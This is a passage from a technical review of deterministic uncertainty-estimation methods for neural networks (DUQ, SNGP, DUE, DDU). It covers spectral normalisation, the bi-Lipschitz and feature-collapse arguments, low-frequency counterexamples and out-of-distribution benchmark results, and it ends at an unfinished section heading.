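The penalty partly conflicts with the classification loss. For a perfectly classified image, the correct class scores 1 and the others 0, so the scores sum to 1. If this held throughout a region, the sum would be constant there and its gradient would be zero, which the penalty is meant to prevent. The network therefore has to fit the labels less closely. Van Amersfoort and colleagues similarly expected the penalty to lower accuracy, because a network that must react to irrelevant changes has a harder classification problem. Designers who know that a change is irrelevant can build that into the architecture, for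 example by using convolutional layers to handle shifts of an image.

However, the penalty does not guarantee that the network keeps x2. If the summed score near the training data changes at rate 1 with x1 and at rate 0 with x2, its gradient is (1, 0). This gradient has length 1, so the penalty is zero even though x2 has no effect on the score. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, but the summed score has only one gradient at each image, so the 3,071 directions perpendicular to it are unconstrained. Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge this gap, call their argument "speculative" and rely on experiments instead. The penalty also acts only at training images, while OOD images lie elsewhere.

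Applying the penalty to the features themselves would be closer to the definition of sensitivity, but computing the full Jacobian took too much computation, and random estimates of it gave inconsistent results on larger datasets. The authors also tried an invertible network, which cannot map two inputs to the same features. It worked on the two moons dataset, but on images they could not get both good accuracy and good uncertainty estimates from it. They concluded that reducing the number of dimensions is an important reason these classifiers work.

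### DUQ's tests on clothing and photographs

In the first image test, van Amersfoort and colleagues trained a network with three convolutional layers and no shortcuts on FashionMNIST and used MNIST digits as OOD images. DUQ had an AUROC of 95.5%, compared with 84.3% for the same architecture with a softmax and 86.1% for an ensemble of five such networks. A method that compares likelihoods from two generative models reached 99.4%.

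Nearly all of DUQ's improvement over the softmax came from its distance-based output layer and loss. The AUROC was already 94.8% without the penalty, and every penalty weight from 0.2 upwards gave a slightly lower score.

The penalty mattered more in the second test, with an 18-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10 and house numbers as OOD images:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| DUQ without the penalty | 86.1% |
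| Single softmax network | 90.6% |
| DUQ with λ = 0.5 | 92.7% |
| Ensemble of five softmax networks | 93.3% |

The authors chose λ without OOD data, by checking how well the uncertainty separated correct from incorrect predictions on validation images. The penalty lowered accuracy from 94.2% to 93.2% and raised the training time per epoch from 27 to 103 seconds, about as long as training five softmax networks.

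The network in this test had shortcuts, but without the penalty DUQ still did worse than an ordinary softmax, so shortcuts alone were not enough for this detector. Van Amersfoort and colleagues suspect that the wide variety within each CIFAR-10 class makes the network more likely to map different images to the same centroid. If so, the problem comes from DUQ's loss, which explicitly pulls each class towards a point, and it may be milder in residual networks trained with a softmax.

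Other researchers found the penalty hard to use on larger problems. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that DUQ failed to reach reasonable quality on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with a 50-layer residual network. The researchers attributed this to the penalty, and got DUQ to train by replacing the penalty with spectral normalisation and tuning carefully. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks* (2024) also removes the penalty, and uses a network that is bi-Lipschitz by construction. The *probly* software library still implements DUQ with the penalty, using a penalty weight of 0.5 and a length scale of 0.1.

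### Distance awareness

Liu, Lin and colleagues introduced SNGP in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*. They begin by asking what probabilities a classifier should output if the labels of OOD inputs may be as unfavourable as possible. For a broad family of scoring rules, which includes the log loss, the best answer with m classes is

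p(y | x) = P(ID)·p_ID(y | x) + (1 − P(ID))·(1/m),

where P(ID) is the probability that x is in-distribution and p_ID is the prediction learned from ID data. For example, suppose a ten-class model gives "cat" a probability of 0.99, but the image has only a 30% chance of being in-distribution. The formula lowers the probability of "cat" to 0.3·0.99 + 0.7·0.1, or about 0.37.

A model does not learn P(ID) from training on ID data. Liu, Lin and colleagues argue that to estimate it, a model needs a good measure of how far an input is from the training data. They call a model distance aware if some measure of its uncertainty is a monotonic function of the average squared distance between the input and the training data. An ordinary last layer lacks this property, because its confidence depends on how far the features are from the boundaries between classes.

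The definition can give the wrong result if taken literally. Suppose half of the training inputs lie at −1 and half at 1. The average squared distance to them is 1 at the empty midpoint and 2 at either group. A model whose uncertainty rose with this distance would therefore be more certain at the midpoint than on its own training data. The method avoids this problem by using a Gaussian process, whose uncertainty depends mainly on the nearest training points.

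Liu, Lin and colleagues say that a distance-aware deep network needs an output layer that responds to distances between features, and features that preserve distances between inputs. The second requirement is the bi-Lipschitz condition. They want it to hold for a meaningful distance, such as the difference in meaning between sentences. But capping the singular values of weight matrices only limits how much the network can change Euclidean distances, which for images are distances between pixel values.

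### A Gaussian process as the last layer

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. SNGP uses one to model each logit as a function of the features. Before training, the logit has variance 1 everywhere, and its values at two inputs with features h and h′ have correlation exp(−‖h − h′‖²/2). Observing the function at one point therefore lowers the variance nearby. After a single noise-free observation, the variance at distance r is 1 − exp(−r²), which is 0.22 at r = 0.5, 0.63 at r = 1 and 0.98 at r = 2. Far from all training features, the variance stays close to 1.

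The exact calculation requires inverting a matrix with one row per training example, which takes time that grows with the cube of the number of examples. SNGP avoids this by passing the features through 1,024 cosine functions with fixed random weights. The inner product of two such output vectors φ approximates the correlation above. Each logit is φᵀβ, and ordinary gradient descent fits the weights β. One pass over the training data in the last epoch yields an approximate covariance matrix Σ for β, and the variance of the logit is φᵀΣφ. Computing the logits and their variances for a new input takes only one pass through the network.

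Van Amersfoort and colleagues object to this approximation in the 2021 paper that introduced their own method, DUE. Enough data can determine all the weights in a layer of fixed size, and the layer's variance then shrinks even where there is no data. They show this for a function of one variable with a gap in the training data. SNGP's approximation gave high uncertainty in the gap after 1,000 training points, but after a million the uncertainty there was as low as on the training data.

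### Spectral normalisation by power iteration

SNGP applies spectral normalisation, intended to preserve distances, to the layers before the Gaussian process. This keeps the largest singular value of each weight matrix W near or below a coefficient c. Power iteration estimates this singular value. It starts with a random vector v, multiplies it by W and then by the transpose of W, scales the result to length one, and repeats. Each round strengthens the component of v along the direction that W stretches the most, so ‖Wv‖ approaches the largest singular value.

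For example, let W have singular values 4 and 2, and let v start with equal components along the two directions. The initial estimate is √10, or about 3.16. After one round it is 3.91, and after two it is 3.99. If the estimate exceeds c, the procedure multiplies W by c divided by the estimate. Otherwise, it leaves W unchanged.

Since v has length one, ‖Wv‖ cannot exceed the largest singular value, so any error makes the estimate too low. With c = 3 and the first estimate of 3.16, the rescaled matrix would still have a singular value of 3.8. SNGP runs only one round per training step. This is usually accurate enough if v carries over between steps, because the weights change little from one step to the next. For convolutions larger than 1×1, implementations typically use a further approximation, which Liu, Lin and colleagues note does not control the true singular values precisely.

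### The proposition and the networks that cite it

The SNGP paper justifies the normalisation with a proposition that applies the limits for a single residual block T times. If the learned part g of each of T blocks has a Lipschitz constant of at most α, the network multiplies distances by at least (1 − α)ᵀ and at most (1 + α)ᵀ. The proposition allows α to equal 1, but its proof assumes α < 1. When α = 1, the lower limit is zero and the features may collapse.

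Every block must also have an identity shortcut, so the input and the features must have the same number of dimensions. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) make this condition explicit in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, the journal version of the work. They also concede that strictly preserving distance is "both impossible and likely undesirable" in practice, partly because image networks reduce the number of dimensions.

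The coefficients used in practice also break the condition on α. DUE uses c = 3. In a block with two convolutions, each with a largest singular value of 3, the Lipschitz constant of g can reach 3·3 = 9. The lower limit on stretching is then 1 − 9 = −8 per block, which guarantees nothing. The SNGP image experiments use c = 6, which allows a Lipschitz constant of 36. Both use a Wide ResNet, a residual network with extra channels, with 28 layers and 12 blocks. Over all 12 blocks, the upper limit on stretching is 10¹² for a Lipschitz constant of 9 per block and about 7·10¹⁸ for 36.

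Liu, Lin and colleagues chose c = 6 because lower values reduced accuracy. They advise trying several coefficients and taking the smallest that keeps the original network's accuracy, so c is a compromise rather than a value derived from the proposition. They acknowledge that their networks need a looser limit than the proposition allows, and say that some other mechanism may preserve the distances.

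The figures of 9 and 36 leave out batch normalisation, which SNGP does not constrain. In a Wide ResNet, a batch normalisation step follows the first convolution of each block. Halving the weights of that convolution halves its outputs and their standard deviation. Batch normalisation divides the outputs by their standard deviation, so the block's result stays almost exactly the same. The cap on the first convolution therefore puts no real limit on g. The batch normalisation step sets the scale instead, and its factors reached about 12 in trained networks. With two such steps and c = 3, the worst case is 9·12·12, or about 1,300.

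DUE also caps the scaling factors of batch normalisation. This gives the whole network a known upper limit on how much it can stretch the distance between inputs, but still no positive lower limit.

Later descriptions often omit these conditions. *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis* (2025), which applies SNGP to tissue images, wrongly calls spectral normalisation equivalent to the bi-Lipschitz condition. A cap on the weights by itself gives only its upper bound. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, says more cautiously that the normalisation makes features approximately distance-preserving, and ranks SNGP among the strongest single-model methods. The ranking is based on test results, which do not depend on whether the proposition applies.

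### SNGP's tests and its two parts

The first tests used two-dimensional data, including the two moons, and a residual network with 12 layers of 128 units. Of the tests, this one is closest to the setting of the proposition, because all the blocks have the same size. With a Gaussian-process layer but no spectral normalisation, the uncertainty still depended strongly on the boundary between the classes, and the network was confident about some points far from the data. With both, the uncertainty closely resembled that of a Gaussian process applied directly to the inputs. So shortcuts alone did not preserve distances well enough for the output layer, even in two dimensions.

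For images, Liu, Lin and colleagues trained Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They report AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, instead of AUROC. Random scoring gives an AUPR equal to the share of the class being detected, so the figures are not comparable across test sets of different composition. For text they used BERT, a language model pre-trained to fill in missing words, and report AUROC as well. They trained each network with neither part of SNGP, with one part, and with both:

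| Parts used | CIFAR-10, house numbers as OOD (AUPR) | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 as OOD (AUPR) | CIFAR-100, house numbers as OOD (AUPR) | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 as OOD (AUPR) | BERT (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 78.1% | 83.5% | 88.2% | 74.5% | 89.7% |
| Spectral normalisation | 97.4% | 85.9% | 87.9% | 74.5% | 92.2% |
| Gaussian process | 97.6% | 88.7% | 87.6% | 74.6% | 94.1% |
| Both (SNGP) | 99.0% | 90.5% | 92.3% | 80.1% | 96.9% |

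SNGP also scored higher than DUQ and an ensemble of ten networks in all four image tests. Its accuracy was nearly the same as the ordinary network's, and it took 6.25 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 38.1 for the ensemble.

The CIFAR-100 results fit the theory well. Neither part helped by itself, but together they raised the AUPR by 4.1 and 5.6 percentage points, as expected if the output layer needs distances that only constrained features provide. The CIFAR-10 results with house numbers fit less well, because spectral normalisation alone raised the AUPR from 78.1% to 97.4%, although the ordinary output layer does not measure distance. Perhaps spectral normalisation helps in some other way, for instance by keeping the network from overfitting.

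*A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) raises the same doubt about its own benchmark. Uncertainty estimates from a variant of SNGP had a correlation of 0.65 with the benchmark's reference values, compared with 0.38 for another method with a Gaussian-process layer. Spectral normalisation is one difference between the two methods. To distinguish whether its effect comes from distance preservation or ordinary regularisation, the paper compares changes in uncertainty with measured changes in distance preservation.

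The BERT experiment is a further reason to doubt that the proposition explains the gains. The training data were sentences that users might type to a chatbot, covering 150 kinds of request, and the OOD inputs were 1,500 sentences that fit none of them. Liu, Lin and colleagues set c to 0.95, which seems to meet the proposition's condition, but they normalised only one layer, the "pooler" between the transformer and the output layer. They did not normalise the transformer's residual blocks because they judged that pre-training had already taught BERT to preserve distances well.

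The pooler has no shortcut, so capping its weights limits how far it can stretch distances but does not stop it from shrinking them. Even so, the cap raised the AUROC from 94.1% to 96.9% when combined with the Gaussian process. The lower limit in the proposition did not cause this gain.

All the Wide ResNets in these tests have shortcuts, as does BERT, so the comparisons measure the effects of spectral normalisation and the output layer but not how much the shortcuts contribute.

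### Why Gaussian-process training can cause collapse

DUE (deterministic uncertainty estimation) also puts a Gaussian process on top of a residual network with spectral normalisation, but approximates the Gaussian process with a small set of learned reference points in feature space; ten were enough in the CIFAR-10 experiments. Van Amersfoort and colleagues developed DUE after asking why deep kernel learning, the older practice of training a network and a Gaussian process together, gave unreliable uncertainty estimates.

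They trace the problem to the training objective, which includes the penalty

log det(K + σ²I),

where K holds the correlations between the training inputs' features and σ² is the variance of the noise. For two inputs with correlation k and no noise, the determinant is 1 − k². At k = 0.5 its logarithm is −0.29, and at k = 0.99 it is −3.9. The objective rewards lower values, so the network gains by moving the features of different inputs together. Noise limits the reward but does not remove it.

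This shows why features of training inputs may merge, but the penalty does not contain any OOD inputs. The features of OOD inputs probably collapse as a side effect of the network learning to discard differences. The argument also does not directly apply to SNGP, which trains with an ordinary classification loss.

To counter collapse, Van Amersfoort and colleagues use spectral normalisation to make the network smooth and residual connections to keep it sensitive to input changes. They also place the Gaussian process directly on the network's 640 features. An earlier method first reduced these features to 25, which increased the risk of collapse.

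With CIFAR-10 as training data and house numbers as OOD inputs, DUE had an AUROC of 95.8%, DUQ and SNGP each had 94.0%, and an ensemble of five networks had 96.7%. An ordinary Wide ResNet with a softmax, which had the shortcuts but neither spectral normalisation nor a distance-based output layer, had 93.2%. The standard error of that last score over five runs was 0.8 percentage points, as large as the difference between it and the scores of DUQ and SNGP.

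## Why downsampling breaks the guarantee, and the low-frequency explanation

Spectral normalisation cannot make an ordinary image classifier bi-Lipschitz, whatever the coefficient, because the classifier turns each image into fewer numbers than the image contains. Smith and colleagues pointed this out in 2021. Three of the five had helped develop DUQ and DUE. The group proposed that these methods work instead because residual networks preserve differences in the coarse structure of images while losing differences in fine detail.

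### Fewer numbers out than in

Theorem 1 in their paper states that a function from n numbers to m numbers cannot be bi-Lipschitz if m is smaller than n. The proof relies on a result that L. E. J. Brouwer published in 1911, which implies that no continuous function can map n-dimensional space into fewer dimensions without giving some inputs the same output. A bi-Lipschitz function is continuous and never gives two inputs the same output, so none can exist when m is smaller than n. Smith and colleagues don't claim the mathematics is new, only that the papers on uncertainty had overlooked it.

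The function f(x1, x2) = x1² + x2², which maps two numbers to one, shows how the collapse happens. At (1, 0) its Jacobian is (2, 0), so the null space is the x2 direction, and a step of 0.1 along x2 changes f by only 0.01. Small steps that each follow the null space at the current point trace a circle. This circle passes through (−1, 0), which is a distance of 2 from the start but has the same value of f.

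The Jacobian of an image network has a large null space. A CIFAR-10 image has 32·32·3 = 3,072 values, and a Wide ResNet with 28 layers and a widening factor of 10 reduces it to 640 features. The network's Jacobian has at most 640 nonzero singular values, so at least 2,432 independent directions lie in its null space. On average, at least 79% of a small random step's squared length lies in that null space.

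A small step of length ε inside the null space changes the features by an amount proportional to ε². If the steps keep roughly the same direction, covering a fixed distance takes a number of steps proportional to 1/ε, so the total change in the features is proportional to ε. With small enough steps, the image can therefore move a long way while its features barely change.

Digital images take only finitely many values, so a positive lower limit L1 could still hold for them, but it would be too small to use. With 256 brightness levels there are 256³⁰⁷² possible images, all at least 1 apart and all within about 7,100 of a mid-grey one. Their features would have to be at least L1 apart and within 7,100·L2 of the grey image's features. A ball in 640 dimensions can hold at most (1 + 14,200·L2/L1)⁶⁴⁰ such points, so L2/L1 must be at least about 25 million. The limits cannot separate ID from OOD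 images once this ratio exceeds about 14,000.

But nearly all of those possible images look like random noise. Photographs fill a tiny part of the space, and neither argument rules out a network preserving the distances between photographs.

The spectral coefficients of 3 to 6 used in practice are a separate problem for the guarantee. A smaller coefficient would fix this, with some loss of accuracy, but would not change the number of dimensions.

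### Dropping pixels

Residual networks shrink their feature maps with strided convolutions. A convolution with stride 2 gives the same result as an ordinary convolution followed by decimation, which keeps only every second row and column. An ordinary convolution can be part of a block that satisfies the block theorem, so Smith and colleagues looked for the collapse in the decimation, which has no weights to learn.

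Keeping every second pixel, starting with the first, turns both the row (1, −1, 1, −1) and the row (1, 1, 1, 1) into (1, 1). The fine stripes now look like a plain surface, an effect known as aliasing.

Whether a difference survives downsampling depends on its frequency. Any row of pixels is a sum of waves, and the finest possible wave has two pixels per cycle, like the stripes. By the Nyquist–Shannon theorem, keeping only every second pixel loses nothing if every wave in the row has more than four pixels per cycle. Waves with fewer than four pixels per cycle reappear as coarser ones.

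BlurPool, a layer Richard Zhang proposed in 2019, blurs the feature map before decimation. The stripes then become approximately (0, 0), so they look like a blank row instead of the plain row. Blurring does not reduce the collapse, because halving the number of values leaves half of the dimensions undetermined either way. But it does make the loss predictable, since only high frequencies disappear.

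A network with two such layers reduces a 32×32 image to an 8×8 map. The low frequencies this map can hold correspond roughly to an 8×8 colour thumbnail of the image, which has 192 values instead of 3,072. Smith and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 images have most of their power in the low frequencies, so a thumbnail can still capture much of the difference between two photographs.

This account treats each channel separately, but a convolution can also preserve fine detail by moving it into new channels, for instance by putting the even pixels in one and the odd pixels in another. The Wide ResNet has room to do this, because its last feature map has 640 channels of 8×8 positions, or 40,960 values, compared with 3,072 in the image. The number of values falls below 3,072 only in the final step, when the network averages each channel over its 64 positions and so keeps only the channel's zero-frequency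 component.

Smith and colleagues set their cutoff to match the last feature map, so their explanation doesn't cover the averaging that follows. DUE and similar detectors use the 640 averages produced by that step.

### Low frequencies in a residual block

The low-frequency explanation works only if residual blocks do not destroy low-frequency differences before the decimation. Most of a block's operations treat each frequency separately. A convolution multiplies each frequency by its own factor, batch normalisation rescales a whole channel and shifts its average, and the shortcut adds two signals frequency by frequency.

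The ReLU is the exception, because it can move content from one frequency to another. The stripes (1, −1, 1, −1) have an average of 0. After a ReLU they become (1, 0, 1, 0), with an average of 0.5, so part of the high-frequency pattern has become low-frequency. This new low-frequency content could cancel the low-frequency difference that the shortcut carries.

Smith and colleagues try to rule this out in three steps:

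- Lemma 1 concerns a band of frequencies that dominates a signal, meaning that it holds more content than any other band of the same width. Spreading the content over neighbouring frequencies cannot increase the share of the dominant band, because everything it receives comes from bands that hold no more than it does.
- Lemma 2 applies this to the ReLU. If low frequencies dominate the difference between two images, the ReLU is supposed to bring the low-frequency versions of the images closer together.
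- Theorem 2 adds convolutions that are contractions. The learned part g then shrinks low-frequency distances by some factor L below 1, so the block should keep at least 1 − L of the low-frequency distance, by the same argument as in the block theorem.

Lemma 2 is false as stated. Let x = (3, 3, 3, −2) and y = (0, 0, 0, −1) be two rows of pixels. Their difference, (3, 3, 3, −1), has an average of 2, and its three other frequency components each have size 1, so frequency zero dominates. After the ReLU, the difference is (3, 3, 3, 0), and its average rises to 2.25.

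Theorem 2 fails on the same example. Let the block be f(x) = x − (8/9)·max(x, 0). Then g consists of a ReLU and a multiplication, and its Lipschitz constant is 8/9. The outputs are (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, −2) and (0, 0, 0, −1). Both average −0.25, so the low-frequency difference is gone, although the example meets every condition of the theorem. The proof wrongly applies Lemma 1, which is about sums of magnitudes, to Euclidean lengths.

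A weaker result does hold. Let s be the length of the low-frequency part of x − y divided by the length of x − y. The outputs of g differ by at most L·‖x − y‖ across all frequencies, so the low-frequency distance after the block is at least (s − L)·‖x − y‖, which is positive when s > L. In the four-pixel example, s is about 0.76 and L is 0.89, so the bound doesn't guarantee any separation. Low frequencies must make up more than 25% of the squared length of the difference when L = 0.5, and more than 81% when L = 0.9.

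Both versions cover a single block. To extend Theorem 2 to a whole network, Smith and colleagues have to assume that low frequencies also dominate the difference between the two feature maps at every later stage. They doubt that anyone can prove this without further constraints on the network, so the explanation depends on whether the assumption holds in trained networks.

### Tests on trained networks

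Smith and colleagues trained Wide ResNets on three datasets, after changing the architecture to fit their analysis. They moved batch normalisation out of g and placed it between the blocks. On shortcuts that change the size of the feature map, they replaced the 1×1 convolution with BlurPool and filled the extra channels with zeros. (Mukhoti and colleagues also changed these shortcuts for DDU.)

The test takes pairs of images from the same batch and checks whether g brings their low-frequency versions closer together. If it does, g cannot completely cancel the low-frequency difference on the shortcut. For FashionMNIST they used a network with 10 layers and 25 training runs per setting. The table gives the percentage of cases that passed:

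| Spectral coefficient | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.95 or 0.99 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | 95% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| 9 | 100% | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| No normalisation | 100% | 86% | 100% | 100% |

Low-frequency contraction was far more common than the condition that was supposed to explain it, which is that low frequencies dominate the difference. This condition held for 86% of the input images but, in the network without normalisation, for only 24%, 25%, 53% and 47% after the four blocks respectively.

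On CIFAR-10, the 28-layer network showed no violations in any block over five runs per setting, at any coefficient or without normalisation. On MNIST, 60% of cases in the first block passed without normalisation and 55% passed with a coefficient of 6, and results varied widely between runs. Smith and colleagues call the results on the three datasets consistent, which seems to overstate their agreement. They also found that on CIFAR-10, networks with coefficients above 1 often violated the property early in training but mostly satisfied it by the end. They have no theoretical explanation for this.

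These results are good evidence that natural images rarely behave like the four-pixel example. But a pair passes the test whether g cancels 1% or 99% of the low-frequency difference, so the percentages don't measure how much of the difference is left after 12 blocks. Each pair came from a single dataset, whereas a detector depends on the distance between an OOD image and the training images. The paper also gives two formulas for the test, and they define different tests. One filters the output of g, as the theorem requires, and the other filters its input.

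Batch normalisation was outside g in these tests, so it could not undo the cap on the weights, whereas in SNGP it can. The results may therefore not apply to the networks that SNGP and DUE use.

The CIFAR-10 results also cast doubt on the purpose of spectral normalisation. If low-frequency distances are preserved equally well without it, their preservation cannot explain why it would improve detection. Normalisation also did not improve detection in this paper. With house numbers as OOD inputs, the AUROC was 95.6% without normalisation, 94.1% with a coefficient of 3 and 93.5% with 0.9. With CIFAR-100, the values were 90.2%, 89.7% and 86.9%. The differences on house numbers are within the noise, but on CIFAR-100 the coefficients that satisfy the block theorem did clearly worse. Smith and colleagues published these numbers only to show that their training setup was reasonable, and do not discuss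 the pattern.

*Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* likewise concludes that its label-free score depends on the quality of the features on clean images, not on smoothness.

### A search for collapsed pairs

Smith and colleagues also searched for failures deliberately. Their algorithm starts from an image x₀ with features y₀ and looks for a distant image with nearly the same features. Following the null space exactly would require the full Jacobian and its singular vectors at every step, which takes too much computation for a large network. The algorithm uses a cheaper rule:

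1. Change the image slightly at random, because the gradient in the next step is not usable at x₀ itself.
2. Compute the gradient of the distance between the current features and y₀, which is the direction in which this distance grows fastest.
3. Pick a random direction, remove the part that lies along the gradient, and take a small step in what remains.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

Each step keeps the features at a roughly constant distance from y₀ while the image moves away from x₀. Small errors accumulate, so the features move a little. Drawing the random directions from a limited range of frequencies can also restrict the search to collapse in coarse structure or fine detail alone.

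In the CIFAR-10 network without normalisation, the search moved images by about 4.5 and their features by 0.67. The features moved by 0.69 when the search was limited to high frequencies, but by only 0.48 when it was limited to low frequencies. The low-frequency explanation predicts that low-frequency changes should move the features most. The order was the same at every coefficient. Smith and colleagues report that the predicted advantage of low frequencies did not appear, but their results show the opposite of the prediction.

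One possible reason is that these networks generally react less to low-frequency changes of a given size. The published numbers do not include random changes of the same size for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the effect comes from the search. With a coefficient of 0.9, the features moved further, by 0.89. This could mean the cap makes collapse harder, but the cap may also change the overall scale of the features.

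In a second experiment, Smith and colleagues put a low-pass filter after every residual block, which forces low frequencies to dominate every feature map. The search could no longer find low-frequency changes that left the features almost the same, although it still succeeded with high-frequency and unrestricted changes. This supports the idea that high frequencies inside the network make low-frequency collapse possible. However, the filters greatly reduced accuracy, and detectors use networks without them.

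### OOD images that differ in fine detail

Suppose an OOD image has the same 8×8 thumbnail as a training image and differs from it only in fine detail, such as the weave of a fabric or the noise of a different camera. The low-frequency distance between the two images is then zero. Even a correct version of Theorem 2 would guarantee nothing in this case, because it guarantees only a fixed fraction of that distance.

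The network may still give this image unusual features. A filter in g can respond to the weave, and the ReLU then turns the response into a positive average that survives downsampling, as it did with the stripes. But training encourages g to learn that filter only if the texture helps to tell the known classes apart. So whether the network can detect unfamiliar fine detail depends on the training task, and the shortcut offers little protection.

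The paper's OOD tests do not show how often this matters. When Smith and colleagues trained on clothing and tested on digits, or the reverse, AUROC was at least 97.9% in every setting, but digits and clothing differ in their overall shapes. Many house numbers probably also differ from animals and vehicles in layout and colour. A more direct test would combine the low frequencies of ID images with the high frequencies of OOD images and check whether the detector still flags the resulting images.

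### The guarantee in papers from 2026

The claim that Theorem 1 rules out is still in use as an assumption. *Efficient Analytic Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Modal Regression* (2026), by researchers at Google and Google DeepMind, predicts quantities such as how much of a video a user will watch. It assumes that spectral normalisation makes the network before the last layer bi-Lipschitz for all pairs of inputs, and cites the SNGP paper for this. The assumption supports a guarantee about OOD inputs. Let d be the distance from an input to the nearest training input, c₁ the lower limit on stretching, R the length of the longest training feature vector, and λ the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of the last layer's weights. Once d is at least R/c₁, the uncertainty is at least

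λ·(c₁d − R)².

The uncertainty therefore grows without limit as the input moves away from the training data. Feature collapse would break this guarantee, no matter how large d is. The experiments use 64 features, so the assumption is false for any input with more than 64 coordinates.

The same paper describes a variant that avoids the problem by appending the raw input to the features. Two of these longer vectors are always at least as far apart as the inputs, so the lower limit holds with c₁ = 1, even without spectral normalisation. For images, this would bring back the reliance on pixel distances that the network was meant to remove.

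Other papers weaken the claim with the word "approximately". *probly* says the distances between SNGP's features approximately reflect those between inputs, despite a spectral coefficient of 6. Its ImageNet experiments use a 50-layer residual network, which normally turns 150,528 pixel values into 2,048 features. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* explains approximate preservation to mean that inputs far from the training data stay far from it in feature space. This may be true of most photographs, and the tests by Smith and colleagues give it some support. But Theorem 1 rules out approximate preservation if it means that every pair of inputs keeps some fixed fraction of its distance. Neither paper specifies whether the claim is meant to cover every pair.

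*Architecture-agnostic Lipschitz-constant Bayesian header and its application to resolve semantically proximal classification* (2026) is more explicit about the gap. It limits the sensitivity of only the layers it adds on top of an existing network, and acknowledges that this gives an upper limit for those layers and "not full bi-Lipschitzness end-to-end". It still concludes that the resulting variance tracks the distance from the training data, which can only be true if the existing network preserves that distance.

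The decimation argument does not apply to data without pixels. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* used 13 tabular datasets, and SNGP was one of the two methods that came closest to the reference uncertainty. In *Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) used spectral normalisation in residual networks only about 10 units wide and five layers deep. The block theorem applies to such a network if its width stays the same and the learned part of every block has a Lipschitz constant of at most 0.9. It then guarantees that distances change by a factor of between 0.00001 and about 25 over five blocks. Jiang and colleagues use the constraint mainly to prevent overfitting, for which only the upper limit matters.

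## Deep Deterministic Uncertainty and its test of residual connections alone

DUQ and SNGP combine constrained features with an output layer that measures distance. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues wanted to know whether these methods rely mainly on the constrained features. Their method, Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), keeps the ordinary softmax layer and training loss. It applies spectral normalisation to a residual network and, after training, fits a probability density to the features. They first described DDU in *Deterministic Neural Networks with Inductive Biases Capture Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (2021), and a revised version of the paper appeared at the CVPR conference in 2023.

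The experiments also apply the density to a residual network without spectral normalisation and to a network without shortcuts. SAFE relies on this comparison to claim that shortcuts by themselves make a network sensitive.

### One score for ambiguity, another for unfamiliarity

A classifier's prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the input. For example, a badly written digit may be either a 4 or a 9, and more training data would not settle which. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of relevant training data, and it should be high for OOD inputs. DUQ's scores do not distinguish the two. An ambiguous digit's features land between the centroids for 4 and 9, so the digit gets a low score for both classes, just as a picture of a shoe would.

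Softmax entropy has a similar problem, which Mukhoti and colleagues explain with ensembles. The entropy of an ensemble's average prediction is the disagreement between its members plus the average entropy of their separate predictions. Suppose this sum is 1 bit for both the ambiguous digit and the shoe. The members agree that the digit is a 4 or a 9, so disagreement might contribute 0.1 bits and their own entropies 0.9. For the shoe, each member may be confident of a different digit, so disagreement might contribute 0.8 bits and their own entropies 0.2. A typical member would then have lower softmax entropy for the shoe than for the digit. This argument applies only when the two sums are similar, so it doesn't prove that softmax entropy always fails.

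DDU therefore checks the density first. If the density is low, it treats the input as OOD and ignores the softmax. Otherwise, it uses the softmax entropy to estimate how ambiguous the input is.

### Fitting a Gaussian to each class

To fit the density, DDU runs the training images through the finished network once. For each class c, it computes the mean μc and the covariance matrix Σc of the features, as well as the share πc of training images that belong to the class. The density at a feature vector z is

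q(z) = π₁·N(z; μ₁, Σ₁) + π₂·N(z; μ₂, Σ₂) + ...,

with one term per class, where N is the Gaussian density. This is called Gaussian discriminant analysis, and it requires no OOD data. With ten classes and 640 features, scoring an image takes about 4 million multiplications, which is little compared with running the network. In a test on segmentation, the task of assigning a class to every pixel, DDU took 264 milliseconds per image, compared with 275 for the ordinary network and 876 for an ensemble of three.

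The Mahalanobis distance uses one covariance matrix for all classes, while DDU uses a separate one for each class. Suppose a feature has a standard deviation of 1 for cats and 3 for trucks. A value 3 away from the class mean is unusual for a cat but ordinary for a truck. If both classes share a variance of 5, the average of 1 and 9, that value is 1.3 standard deviations from the class mean in both cases, so the detector doesn't flag the unusual cat.

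With a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, sharing the covariance lowered the AUROC from 91.34% to 82.90% on CIFAR-100 and from 91.07% to 82.48% on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. On house numbers it raised the AUROC from 97.86% to 98.41%. Changing the covariance doesn't change the network or its sensitivity, so a detector's AUROC is a poor measure of how sensitive the network is.

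Separate covariance matrices also need many images per class. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, but the Wide ResNet has 640 features. A covariance matrix estimated from 500 images has a rank of at most 499, so the estimated variance is zero in at least 141 directions and the matrix has no inverse. An implementation has to work around this, for instance by adding a small constant to the diagonal, but the density then depends heavily on that constant.

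One of Mukhoti and colleagues' checks probably shows this effect. They trained an 18-layer residual network with 512 features on subsets of a digit dataset. With about 120 training images per class, the average log density of the test images was about −2.7·10¹⁴. With about 1,200 per class, it was −1,279. They interpret the rise to mean that density measures how much relevant data the network was trained on. But the smaller subset has fewer images per class than the network has features, and this alone could explain most of the rise.

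### Average pooling and leaky ReLUs

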